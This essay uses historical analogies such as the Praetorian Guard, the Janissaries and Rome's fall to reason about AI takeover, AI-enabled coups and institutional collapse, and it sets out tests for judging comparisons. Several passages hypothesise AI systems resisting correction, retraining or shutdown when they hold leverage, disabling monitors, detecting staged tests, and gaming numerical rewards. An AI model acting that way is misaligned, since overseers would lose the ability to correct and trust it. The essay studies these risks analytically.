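# Using past empires and collapses to reason about AI risk

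## Why people compare AI with past empires

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from history. They compare AI to the soldiers who installed and removed Roman emperors, to the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Inca state, or to whatever hollowed out the institutions of the late Roman West. Each comparison takes a lesson from a past episode (the source case) and applies it to a new situation (the target). Here the target is some harm from AI systems that outperform people at the work that power depends on.

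People turn to history because the worst harms feared from AI have never happened. An aviation regulator can estimate risk by dividing crashes by flights. No such data exist for a loss of human control to AI because the systems in question are not yet in use, so the lack of past disasters offers little reassurance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes a field with deep uncertainty and little precedent. Most research on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting risk thresholds or ranking safeguards. Tests on existing systems can address parts of the problem, such as whether a model will disable the software that monitors it, but no laboratory test can reproduce a whole society losing control.

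Empires offer a long record of ruling groups that lost control to people they had hired or underestimated. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that people also commonly compare AI with nuclear weapons, often because of the scale of the possible harm.

### The outcomes people fear

An AI takeover would mean AI systems taking control of the world against human wishes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the usual version of this risk "decisive" because it involves an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

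Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, even without any AI system plotting to take power.

A small group of people might also use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that tests fail to find, or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

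The fourth fear is a collapse of institutions, meaning that courts, markets, universities or the press stop working well enough to hold a society together. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" version, many smaller harms weaken these systems until a modest shock causes them to collapse. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI systems already in use erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. Their claim is contested, and Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, lists a January 2026 reply by Andrew Perlman. Of the four fears, this is the only one for which direct evidence could already be building up, so assessing it depends less on historical comparison.

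An AI takeover and a coup by a few people using AI can overlap. Forethought points out that a person might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and then lose power to them. Still, the two outcomes call for different historical comparisons. The AI disobeys in a takeover, but it may obey perfectly in a coup, and a lesson about disloyal servants would then be misleading.

### One Roman story, four uses

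A historical comparison can illustrate an idea, suggest a hypothesis, show that something is possible, or support a probability estimate. Writers can use a single episode from Rome for all four purposes, and they switch between them without saying so. Evidence that is good enough for one purpose may be worthless for another.

The Praetorian Guard began as the bodyguard of Augustus, the first Roman emperor, according to Guy de la Bédoyère's *The Praetorian Guard*. In AD 193 its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and then sold his throne, according to Herodian's *History of the Emperors*. Sulpicianus, the prefect of the city, bid from inside the Guard's camp, while Didius Julianus, a rich senator, bid from the gates. Cassius Dio, a historian who was in Rome at the time, says that the bids rose gradually to 20,000 sesterces per soldier, until Julianus added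 5,000 at once (passage reproduced in *205*, on the history site Executed Today). Julianus reigned for a little over two months before he was killed. His successor, Septimius Severus, then captured the Guard by a trick, according to Herodian.

The Praetorian Guard's auction of the Roman throne in 193 AD is a good illustration of the idea that guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to betray him. A writer who only wants to illustrate that idea could also use an invented kingdom, because an illustration has to fit the idea but needs no evidence about the past.

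The Praetorian Guard's auction of the Roman throne to Didius Julianus in 193 CE suggests two nearly opposite hypotheses about AI. The first is that a ruler who depends more on a single armed force close at hand is more exposed to its demands, so a government defended by one family of AI systems might be similarly exposed. The second is that AI could remove a limit on rulers' power. Forethought observes that even dictators have so far needed other people to fight and administer for them, which spreads power around. The soldiers could have refused Julianus, but a usurper with obedient machines would not need to bargain with soldiers. Because the auction suggests both hypotheses, it cannot show which is right. That takes other cases, evidence about AI systems themselves, and an argument that the same causes are at work in the historical case and in AI (structural similarity, as opposed to surface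 resemblance). In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) calls his own historical analogies "mainly heuristic" and does not expect AI to repeat any of them exactly.

An existence proof shows that something can happen, without showing how often, and it works only if the story is true. The German historian Niebuhr refused to believe that two men had bid against each other as at an auction. A biographical entry on Julianus in the online collection Perseids replies that no event in ancient history has better evidence behind it, since Dio was in the city and attended the senate that same night. The military history site Weapons and Warfare accepts the bidding but advises caution about the theatrical detail. That detail hardly matters here, because even if the soldiers merely compared two promises of money, without the shouting, they still chose an emperor by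 price. This refutes the claim that a ruler's own protectors would never do such a thing. It is not enough to show that AI systems could, because the soldiers were moved by pay and a grudge against Pertinax, and somebody still has to explain what would move a machine instead and what would give it the means.

Estimating how often bodyguards turn on rulers requires counting the cases in which they did not. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Praetorian Guard from Julianus to Severus* (2017), the events of 193 gave the Guard its first truly significant role in imperial politics for well over a century. The count has to include those quiet decades, and also the guards of other courts who never rebelled. The answer will depend on whether the unit is years, reigns or guard corps, and on when the count stops. Stopping in March 193, when the soldiers had sold the empire, gives a different picture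 from stopping that summer, when they were Severus's prisoners. Even a careful count would yield a base rate (how often an outcome occurred within some set of past events) only for bodyguards, and would not settle whether AI belongs in that set. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), who gathered candidate sets in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, grants that AI of superhuman generality is in a real sense unprecedented.

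### Miller's thirteen precedents

The Guard reappears in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a long essay by the economist James Miller published in the journal *SuperIntelligence* and on the forum LessWrong. Miller argues that because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has never existed, warnings about it are easy to dismiss as fearmongering. He therefore pairs thirteen risks with harms that have already occurred, to show that the worries follow familiar patterns. His cases come from biology, business and engineering as well as from empires.

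| Risk from superintelligence | One of Miller's precedents |
|---|---|
| Takeover by a more capable party | Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men |
| Power-seeking as a means to any goal | Revolutionaries of very different beliefs all went for the army, police and press |
| Hired power that turns inward | The Praetorian Guard, the Janissaries, the Mamluks |
| Pursuit of a flawed measure | Soviet factories met nail quotas with useless nails |
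| Events too fast for human control | Faulty trading software cost Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes |
| Rewriting of human values | Fungi steer infected ants to places that suit the fungus |
| Competitive races to the bottom | Fishing fleets drove North Atlantic cod to commercial collapse |
| Systems that run on suffering | The Congo Free State enforced rubber quotas with mutilation |
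| Costs dumped on bystanders | Makers of leaded gasoline profited while children absorbed the lead |
| Leaders who gamble knowingly | The great powers mobilised in July 1914 |
| Selection for deception | Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and cheated on them |
| Systems too entrenched to remove | Rival powers propped up the late Ottoman Empire for fear of its collapse |
| Drift away from founding values | The Franciscans began in poverty and came to depend on property |

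The first comparison is with hired power. In Miller's account, a ruler hands fighting or tax collection to a force stronger than his own guards, and only pay and a thin contract keep it obedient. Once it holds the fortresses and the treasury, the ruler is worse off than if he had never hired it. The Janissaries, the infantry corps of the Ottoman sultans, are his most instructive example because the sultans tried so hard to prevent this. Their officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, raised them in barracks and made them the sultan's legal slaves, with no kin or province to be loyal to. This worked for generations, but then the corps formed local ties in Istanbul and grew rich. Its men killed the reforming sultan Osman II and blocked Selim III's military reforms before Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

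AI developers also try to produce loyalty by controlling an upbringing from the start, and the Janissaries are good evidence that such control does not guarantee loyalty. The comparison may not extend much further. City life and wealth, acquired over generations after training had ended, changed the corps. An AI system would need some counterpart to these to change in the same way, and Miller's account of the Janissaries does not include one.

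The comparison between AI and past uses of flawed measures holds up better. Soviet planners wanted useful nails but set targets in tons, so factories made a few huge nails that nobody could use. Buyers of milk powder in China wanted protein but tested for nitrogen, so suppliers watered down the milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the tests, but infants suffered kidney damage, and some died. In both cases, an overseer couldn't easily check what he cared about and rewarded a number instead, and the producer found it easier to raise the number than to supply what the overseer wanted. This can happen without ambition, resentment or any other trait peculiar to people. Developers who train an AI system on a numerical reward create the same arrangement, and the system may find the same kind of shortcut.

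The nails and the milk do not show that the damage would be catastrophic, since bad nails did not bring down the Soviet state. To conclude that civilisation would be lost, Miller also has to claim that a far stronger optimiser would do irreversible harm before anyone corrected it. That may well be right, but it has to be supported by facts about AI.

A catalogue like this can rebut the claim that nothing of the kind has ever happened, and it can show designers which arrangements deserve suspicion. One reader on LessWrong planned to use the essay whenever somebody asked how an AI could actually take over, which is a fair use for it. But the essay's fifteen references include no work of history, and Miller says he wrote it with extensive help from AI. Anyone who wants to use its examples as proof that such things have happened will have to look up the history elsewhere.

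Miller's list of cases cannot show how often the outcomes it describes occur. The section on hired power contains ten cases, from Carthage's unpaid mercenaries to IBM's dealings with Microsoft. If twenty employers in history had taken on such a force, ten betrayals would be a rate of one in two, but if two thousand had, the rate would be one in two hundred. The ten cases would be the same either way, because Miller chose them for how they ended. This is selection on the outcome, and a longer list would not fix it. The list also contains somewhat fewer distinct cases than it appears to, because factory farming, plantation slavery, cancer and nuclear launch-on-warning each appear under two risks.

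Every section of the essay opens by asserting a "significant risk" of catastrophe, but the size of the risk depends on how often such catastrophes happen, which the cases don't show. In a comment under the LessWrong version of *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that the article would have been stronger if it had included successful defenses. Jedlička makes a related complaint about scenarios of gradual decline, in which every feedback makes matters worse and nobody mounts serious opposition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also gives each risk a historical precedent, but it covers the differences as well as the similarities, which helps readers judge whether a precedent fits. It still leaves out cases where the catastrophe didn't happen, such as bodyguards who stayed loyal or small expeditions that the larger empire wiped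 out.

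## How to tell a structural comparison from a surface one

Any two situations have something in common, so a comparison supports a conclusion about AI only if the shared features are the ones that produced the outcome. The Praetorian Guard and an AI system that ran a government's defences would both protect a ruler, cost a great deal and work through the night. The cost and the night shifts had nothing to do with why the Guard sold the throne, so sharing them would not make an AI system more likely to do the same.

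### From counting similarities to tracing causes

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants. They orbit the sun as the Earth does, they turn on their axes, and several of them have moons. John Stuart Mill later proposed tallying such likenesses. If two things agree in nine of ten known properties, he reasoned, the chance that they share a further one is nine in ten. (He still rejected Reid's argument, because people knew so little about the planets.)

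Counting similarities and differences is not a sound way to judge a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that there is no agreed way to count properties, and that whoever presents the comparison chooses which ones to list, depending on whether they want to defend it or criticise it. Some similarities are also worthless, however many there are. For example, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would expect lines of equal length to do so.

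In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out a comparison as two columns, one for the source and one for the target, with matching features side by side. She required causal relations within the source column, connecting the shared features to the feature that the argument carries over. Reid's argument would need some causal link between, say, having a moon and supporting life. Hesse also ruled out comparisons in which the target is known to lack an essential cause. Physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, but then they discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to how fluids flow, so by Hesse's standard the comparison had to be dropped. She also required the two cases to share observable features, which is harder to defend, since mathematicians reason well by analogy without them.

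Requiring a known cause may be too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning, although he knew of no cause connecting this property to the other twelve. The prediction was reasonable, and he proposed testing it, writing "Let the experiment be made." Someone who compares an AI takeover with a Roman coup cannot run the whole experiment, so they must rely much more on knowing the causes.

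The psychologist Dedre Gentner came to a similar view by studying how people reason. According to her structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, people understand an analogy by lining up the relations in two situations. They then carry over whatever else is connected to those relations, and leave isolated attributes behind. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, illustrate this with a bathtub. The water in a tub rises as long as more flows in than drains out, and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises as long as emissions exceed removal. A person who sees the parallel can infer that carbon dioxide will fall only when removal exceeds emissions. People ignore details such as what water looks like or whether the tub contains bubble bath, because these play no part in the relation between inflow, outflow and level. The common pattern of relations is a structural similarity. A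 dishwasher and a clothes dryer have a surface similarity, since they look alike but work differently.

Gentner also found that people prefer analogies that match a large, connected system of relations. This preference is not a safe guide to the truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an argument about Mars. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But life was more likely on the ancient planet, because cold hinders life.

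An AI system that its developers have shaped from the start resembles the Janissaries, whom the Ottomans trained from boyhood, more than it resembles hired mercenaries. But that upbringing kept the Janissaries loyal for generations, so on this point the closer match gives less reason to expect a revolt.

The philosopher Paul Bartha (2010) starts from causes rather than overall resemblance, and sets two conditions. The first, prior association, requires the person arguing to state how the known shared features are connected, within the source case, to the one being inferred. The second, potential for generalisation, requires a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. In his example from geometry, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all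 boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would identify the assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and ask whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions.

Which features of a historical event are critical to a comparison depends on how the historian explains the event. If the Praetorian Guard sold the throne because soldiers always want more pay, the comparison with AI depends on whether AI systems will want anything comparable. If the Guard sold it because nobody else in Rome could stop them, the comparison depends on whether anyone could stop the AI. Someone who says only that "the Guard betrayed the emperor" hasn't explained why it happened, and so can't tell which of these questions to ask about AI.

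Bartha promises little even to an argument that meets both conditions. It shows that a conclusion deserves investigation, without showing how probable it is.

### How people pick the wrong comparison

Experiments suggest that people use an analogy well once someone points it out, but are much worse at finding a useful one themselves. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

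In an experiment with 143 students, some read a story before attempting the problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under a large force. He sends small groups, which won't set off the mines, down many roads at once. Of the students who read this story, 76% proposed the converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of those who read no story. Another group read a version with the same fortress, roads and manoeuvre, but in which the general was staging a parade for a dictator and had no enemy to overcome. Only 49% of this group proposed the converging rays.

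The experimenters had told these students that the story might help. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, believing that they were taking a memory test. When the experimenters hinted that one of the stories might be useful, 11 of 12 students solved the tumour problem. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and two of those three said they had not thought of using the stories. The groups were small, but the gap was too wide to be explained by chance. Both groups recalled the story equally well, so forgetting does not explain the gap. In a final experiment, students learned the fortress story without the distractors, and 43% found the solution before any hint and 76% by the end.

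Two lesser-known results in the same paper matter more for arguments about AI. Students who had read the fortress story made an average of 1.2 other proposals, compared with 2.1 for students who had read no story. A good analogy seems to narrow the search for solutions as well as guide it. Analogies could also transfer a bad idea from one problem to another. In one experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of these 24 later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This does not work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

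People can miss useful cases that they remember well, because the similarities that bring an old case to mind can differ from those that make a comparison sound. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) examined the two separately. Participants read a large set of stories, and later read new ones that resembled them in different ways. The new stories tended to remind them of old ones with similar characters and settings. But when participants judged how sound a match was, they gave more weight to shared patterns of cause and effect, so most of the stories they had recalled were not good matches by their own standard.

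Psychologists have argued about how far this holds outside the laboratory. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) reported that the field had no consensus on whether memory responds to distant analogies at all. Critics later objected that memorising an experimenter's stories is an artificial task, and showed that people produce many more analogies when trying to persuade somebody. But those people might be inventing analogies rather than remembering them. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study by Trench and Minervino that avoided this problem by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that the participants had already seen. Participants had to argue about a situation analogous to one in a film. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it did not.

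People do sometimes recall a case that shares only its structure with the one at hand, but they recall structural matches much more often when the surface details are also alike. A writer who worries about machines seizing power will probably think of armies and palaces long before Soviet nail factories, even though the nail quotas have more in common with how developers train AI. Experts find structural matches more often than novices, and according to Gentner and Smith they are quicker to reject misleading ones. Stating the pattern in general terms before searching also seems to help, and Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) propose this remedy in *Reviving inert knowledge*.

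Irrelevant similarities can change what people recommend as well as what they remember. *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, reports three studies of this effect. When 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players, they gave higher ratings if the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. Gilovich also asked 42 political science students what should be done about an invented international crisis. Some versions contained irrelevant reminders of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and others contained irrelevant reminders of Vietnam. These details influenced what the students recommended. The students were not officials with real responsibilities, but Yuen Foong Khong's study of American decisions on Vietnam suggests that officials have the same weakness.

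An analogy can also create false memories. In experiments by Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar, which Gentner and Smith describe, participants read about a current issue, such as legalising marijuana, and then read an analogy with another, such as the end of Prohibition. In a later test, they often "recognised" statements about marijuana that they had never read, because they had read equivalent statements about alcohol and carried them over without noticing. Readers of an essay comparing AI to the Praetorian Guard could likewise misremember something they had read only about soldiers as a fact about AI.

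### Should people stop using analogies?

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who debate AI risk should mostly stop relying on analogies and argue directly about how AI systems work. He had collected comparisons of AI to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses, the sorcerer's apprentice, and a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to maul the people who raised it kindly. Barnett accepted that such comparisons can explain an idea or show that something is logically possible, but he objected to people treating them as evidence of what AI will probably be like.

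For that purpose, he argued, the choice of comparison is arbitrary. Someone who compares AI with a chimpanzee could just as well have chosen a golden retriever, which people also raise and which hardly ever mauls them. He made the same point about human evolution. Some writers infer that AI may not want what its training rewarded, because evolution selected people for passing on their genes and people nevertheless use contraception. But they could have compared training with what one person learns in a lifetime, and the lesson would be less clear. A comparison picked because it gives the right feeling adds nothing to what the speaker already believed. Choosing historical cases by how they ended has the same fault.

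Barnett also objected that a vivid analogy leaves listeners thinking they have a specific, credible model of AI when nobody has one. The Prohibition experiments give this some support by showing that people absorb inferences from an analogy without noticing, but they do not show that this happens often in debates about AI or that it changes many minds.

Barnett's critics pointed out that people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, so the retriever is a more selective choice than the chimpanzee. Barnett replied that breeders selected dogs for good behaviour, as developers do with AI systems, whereas nobody does this with chimpanzees. This exchange is more useful than either animal on its own because it raises a question about causes, namely whether selecting a system for how it behaves in training produces a disposition that lasts when circumstances change.

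Several critics wanted to keep analogies but set stricter rules for them. One proposed that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival and explain why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. Another suggested treating analogies as weak evidence, ranked below explicit models and base rates from a well-chosen reference class, though forecasters disagree about how to choose the class. A further reply was that a ban would also discourage helpful analogies, because people stop using a form of argument when their community makes it socially awkward.

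Others doubted that anyone can do without analogies. Barnett had written that he expected AI systems to grow up inside human society and fill roles that people made for them, and one reader objected that this implicitly compared them to children. Barnett replied that he had offered it as a picture, not an argument. The reader still had a point, because arguments about future AI systems that appeal only to current trends also have assumptions, and these can be harder to spot than the assumptions in an explicit analogy.

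On balance, Barnett is right about analogies that people use to show that something is likely, and his critics are right that this is no reason to give up other analogies. One AI researcher in the discussion described a useful habit of making sure he could restate every analogy in his own writing in abstract terms. If the argument still holds without the comparison, the analogy was only there to explain it. Otherwise, the analogy was supporting the conclusion and needs checking.

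### A test in seven steps

Most of the steps below for checking a historical comparison come from Hesse, Gentner and Bartha, and the experiments and Barnett's complaint suggest the rest. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May devised an earlier method to help government officials decide what to do about a crisis. The steps here have the narrower purpose of finding out what a past case implies about AI.

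1. State the claim about AI precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Name the mechanism that produced the outcome in the source case, in words that would fit other cases too.
3. Check that historians support this explanation, and not only the story.
4. Map each causal link onto a counterpart in AI.
5. List the disanalogies that touch the mechanism.
6. Look for cases with the same cause and another outcome.
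7. Say what people should observe in AI if the comparison holds, and what they should observe if it does not.

The Praetorian Guard's auction of the Roman throne in AD 193 can serve as a test case. "AI might betray its masters" is too vague a lesson to draw from it, because almost any future would fit. A better version is that if a government entrusts its defence to one family of AI systems, and no independent force can stop them, those systems will eventually use their position to extract concessions. This claim could turn out to be false, and it specifies which arrangement is dangerous.

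A matching mechanism might be that one armed body is the strongest force near the ruler, its members can act together, they want something the ruler can grant or refuse, and they expect to get away with taking it. None of this is specific to Rome, so a reader could look for the same pattern in a Chinese court or a modern republic. Describing the pattern in general terms also guards against the habit, seen in the memory experiments, of choosing a case because its surface details match.

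The soldiers' motive is the part of the auction explanation that most needs checking. The mechanism does not depend on how theatrical the bidding was, but it would be weaker if Dio exaggerated the soldiers' greed. Dio was a senator and may have had little sympathy for soldiers who removed emperors, so a careful reader would want other evidence before treating pay as the main cause.

| Causal link in Rome | Counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
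|---|---|---|
| The Guard was the strongest force in the city | One family of systems runs the defences | Only if a government chooses this arrangement |
| Soldiers in one camp could agree on a plan | Copies of one model could coordinate, or reach the same decision separately | Plausibly, and perhaps more easily than among soldiers |
| The soldiers wanted money and resented discipline | The systems have some aim that leverage over the government would serve | Unknown, and the Roman case cannot settle it |
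| The soldiers expected to escape punishment | The systems expect that nobody will shut them down or retrain them | Depends on what controls remain |

The mapping shows that the comparison is weakest on motive. Anyone who believes an AI system would have the relevant kind of motive has to argue for this from what is known about training.

The differences worth listing between a cohort of soldiers and a computer system are those that would strengthen or break a link in the chain. Developers can put a system through thousands of staged temptations before they trust it, which no emperor could do with his guards. That weakens the comparison, unless the system can tell a staged temptation from a real one. But Rome also had armies in the provinces, and Severus had one behind him when he disarmed the Guard. A government whose AI systems ran all of its forces would have no separate army to use against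 them, so its position could be worse than Rome's.

The search for other outcomes starts with the Guard itself, which was strong and close to the ruler for decades before 193 without selling the throne. Those two conditions were therefore not enough to produce a sale. Something else had to change, perhaps the sudden discipline under Pertinax or the lack of an obvious heir, and the claim about AI should include a counterpart to that change. This step is the easiest to skip, because uneventful periods are less interesting to write about, but it is also the best protection against the selectiveness that Barnett complained of.

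Finally, if leverage is what matters, AI systems that control something their overseers need should resist correction more often than equally capable systems that control nothing. The difference should grow when the overseers threaten to replace them. Researchers can test both predictions on a small scale with existing systems. If a system resists just as often without leverage, the Praetorian Guard's mechanism does not explain its resistance, though the system might still be dangerous for another reason.

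The auction comparison meets Bartha's modest standard of suggesting a hypothesis worth testing. Two of its four links depend on decisions that governments and developers have yet to make, and the link about motive remains an open question. The comparison with Soviet nail quotas is stronger because developers already train AI on numerical rewards, and every link has a counterpart in that practice.

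### How much a parallel should change a probability

If a comparison passes the test, the likelihood ratio determines how much it should raise confidence in the claim about AI. This ratio is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the finding is useless as evidence, and a larger ratio means it favours the claim.

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Someone gives a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, then looks for a Roman parallel. Roman history is long and full of betrayals, so the chance of finding a decent parallel is high either way, at 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125.

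Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true. The search finds a Roman parallel for 90 of the true claims and 720 of the 900 false ones. Of the 810 claims with a parallel, 90 are true, or about 11%. Finding a parallel, however gripping, therefore raises the probability that a claim is true only from 10% to about 11%.

This person would have learned more from a failed search. The search fails for 10 of the true claims and 180 of the false ones, so a claim with no parallel has about a 5% chance of being true. When nearly every claim has a precedent somewhere, failing to find one is more informative because it happens less often.

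Adding more parallels helps less than it seems to. If ten separate findings each had a ratio of 1.125, multiplying them together would raise the claim's probability from 10% to about 27%. But multiplying is valid only if the findings are independent, and ten stories from one search are not. Someone who has already found nine treacherous bodyguards will almost certainly find a tenth, whether or not the claim about AI is true, so the tenth has a ratio very close to 1. Miller's ten cases of hired power therefore count for much less than ten independent pieces of evidence.

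By comparison, an experimental result has a likelihood ratio of 4 if it has a 0.8 chance of occurring when the claim is true and a 0.2 chance when it is false. Out of the same thousand claims, 80 true ones and 180 false ones would produce this result, so the claim's probability rises to 80 in 260, or about 31%. The experiment on whether AI systems resist correction more when they have leverage could provide evidence of this kind, if people who disagree about AI first agreed on how likely each result would be.

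Philosophers have doubts about using analogies in this sort of calculation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the content of an analogical argument may not reduce to a single statement that could serve as evidence. Everyone in the debate also already knew about the Praetorian Guard, and a known fact should not change a probability that already accounts for it. The example above avoids these difficulties by treating the result of a search as the evidence. This fairly describes what happens when a writer looks for precedents, but it leaves out any insight the precedent gives into causes. A parallel that leads someone to a mechanism they had never considered may justify a change of far more than one percentage point, although the extra confidence should come from checking the mechanism.

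History can produce higher ratios too, if people use it to investigate a question whose answer is uncertain. A historian could list every palace guard, note which ones had a rival force nearby, and compare how often each kind turned on its ruler. A large difference would be hard to explain if rival forces had no effect. One more example of a guard murdering an emperor would be weaker evidence, because it would be easy to find either way.

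## The fall of the Western Roman Empire as a warning about institutions

Rome is the best-known example of a powerful state that lost the ability to govern, so it is an obvious comparison for anyone who fears that AI will weaken courts, armies or civil services. Historians agree on most of the events but not on their causes, and some doubt that "fall" is the right word.

The Roman Republic began around 509 BC and conquered most of the Mediterranean before civil wars destroyed it. Augustus won the last of these wars in 31 BC and became the first emperor. The historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Rome: Decline and Fall?* (2022) that the early emperors governed about 50 million people with a few hundred senior officials and left courts, markets and public works to city councils.

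The empire nearly broke up between 235 and 284. *Resource Transitions and Energy Gain* (Tainter, Allen and colleagues, 2003) counts 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers in those years. Diocletian and Constantine then rebuilt the state around a central bureaucracy of about 35,000 officials. Emperors increasingly shared power, and after 395 the eastern and western halves had separate courts.

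In 376, Goths fleeing the Huns entered the empire. Two years later they killed the eastern emperor Valens in battle at Adrianople, and in 410 they sacked Rome. Other groups took Gaul, Spain and North Africa, and in 476 the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy. The Eastern Empire, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until the Ottoman Turks captured the city in 1453.

### What historians think brought it down

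Edward Gibbon, who published his *Decline and Fall* between 1776 and 1788, mostly blamed the Romans themselves. He thought the empire had grown too large, its soldiers had become idle, and Christianity had drawn young men away from the army. In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), a dialogue between the Oxford historians Bryan Ward-Perkins and Peter Heather, Ward-Perkins says Gibbon's view of Christianity was influenced a good deal by the anticlerical mood of his century. Historians today have much the same texts as Gibbon, plus decades of archaeology.

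Heather places the cause outside the empire. In the third century a new dynasty, the Sasanians, made Persia a rival superpower. Rome raised larger armies to hold it off, which used up most of its spare revenue, and from then on it had to keep about a third of its forces in the east. Meanwhile the Germanic peoples beyond the Rhine and Danube had formed larger and stronger political units, partly because they lived beside an aggressive empire. The Huns then pushed many of them to migrate in two waves, around 376 and 405. Every province Rome lost had paid taxes, so each loss left less money for soldiers and made the next loss more likely.

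Ward-Perkins agrees that the invasions were violent and decisive, but he is more interested in what people lost. He uses archaeology to argue that living standards in the West fell to levels he calls prehistoric. Painted signs and graffiti covered the walls of Pompeii, for instance, and no western town depended on writing that much for centuries after the empire ended. Devereaux adds that Rome shrank from a million people to about 80,000, and that the inhabitants of Arles moved inside their amphitheatre and used it as a town wall. He also notes that late Roman field armies often had around 40,000 professional soldiers, whereas the major armies of the Frankish kings had 10,000 to 20,000 men, mostly amateurs.

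Other historians describe a transformation. Walter Goffart called the end of the Western Empire "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand", meaning that emperors had settled barbarian groups as a matter of policy, without great violence, and that the new kingdoms kept many Roman institutions. The review article *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* (2007) suggests that historians disagree partly because those who emphasise decline tend to study the economy and material remains of the West, while those who emphasise continuity tend to study religion and literature, often in the East. Devereaux thinks both groups are right about their own evidence. Language, religion and literature carried on, but cities and central government did not. Cities and government matter most for a comparison about institutions.

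Kyle Harper's book *The Fate of Rome* (2017) adds climate and disease to the causes of Rome's fall. According to a summary on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), a pandemic under Marcus Aurelius interrupted the empire's growth, and then drought, pestilence and political trouble broke it apart in the mid-third century. The empire was rebuilt but lost its coherence around 400.

Zonneveld, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change, society, and pandemic disease in Roman Italy*, studied a sediment core from the sea floor off southern Italy. Each sample covers about three years, and its fossil algae indicate how warm the late summer and autumn were. They found cold phases at about 160–180, 245–275 and after 530, and each coincided with one of the three great pandemics of Roman times. However, none of those pandemics began in the fifth century, when the West lost its provinces. Climate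 may still have contributed indirectly. A table in *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies*, based on Harper, lists a fourth-century drought on the steppe that could have driven the Huns west, with question marks beside both the drought and its effect.

Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018), in *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, severely criticise Harper. They argue that he built a persuasive story about the sixth-century plague on little evidence and left out human decisions. Bresson (2020), in *Fates of Romes*, is more favourable and thinks ancient historians can no longer ignore climate and disease, but warns against Harper's determinism.

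Rome is one of the main cases in the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's general theory of collapse. He observes that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding specialists, rules and layers of organisation. All of this takes labour, money or energy. People usually try the least demanding solutions first, so each further increase in complexity tends to bring a smaller benefit for the resources it uses. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, illustrates this with American dairy farmers, who between 1850 and 1910 began milking through the winter and improved feeding and hygiene. The yield per cow rose by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. A society that continues like this for long enough has little in reserve for the next emergency. It may collapse, which for Tainter means losing complexity quickly, but it may also simplify itself and survive,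 or find new sources of energy to support further growth.

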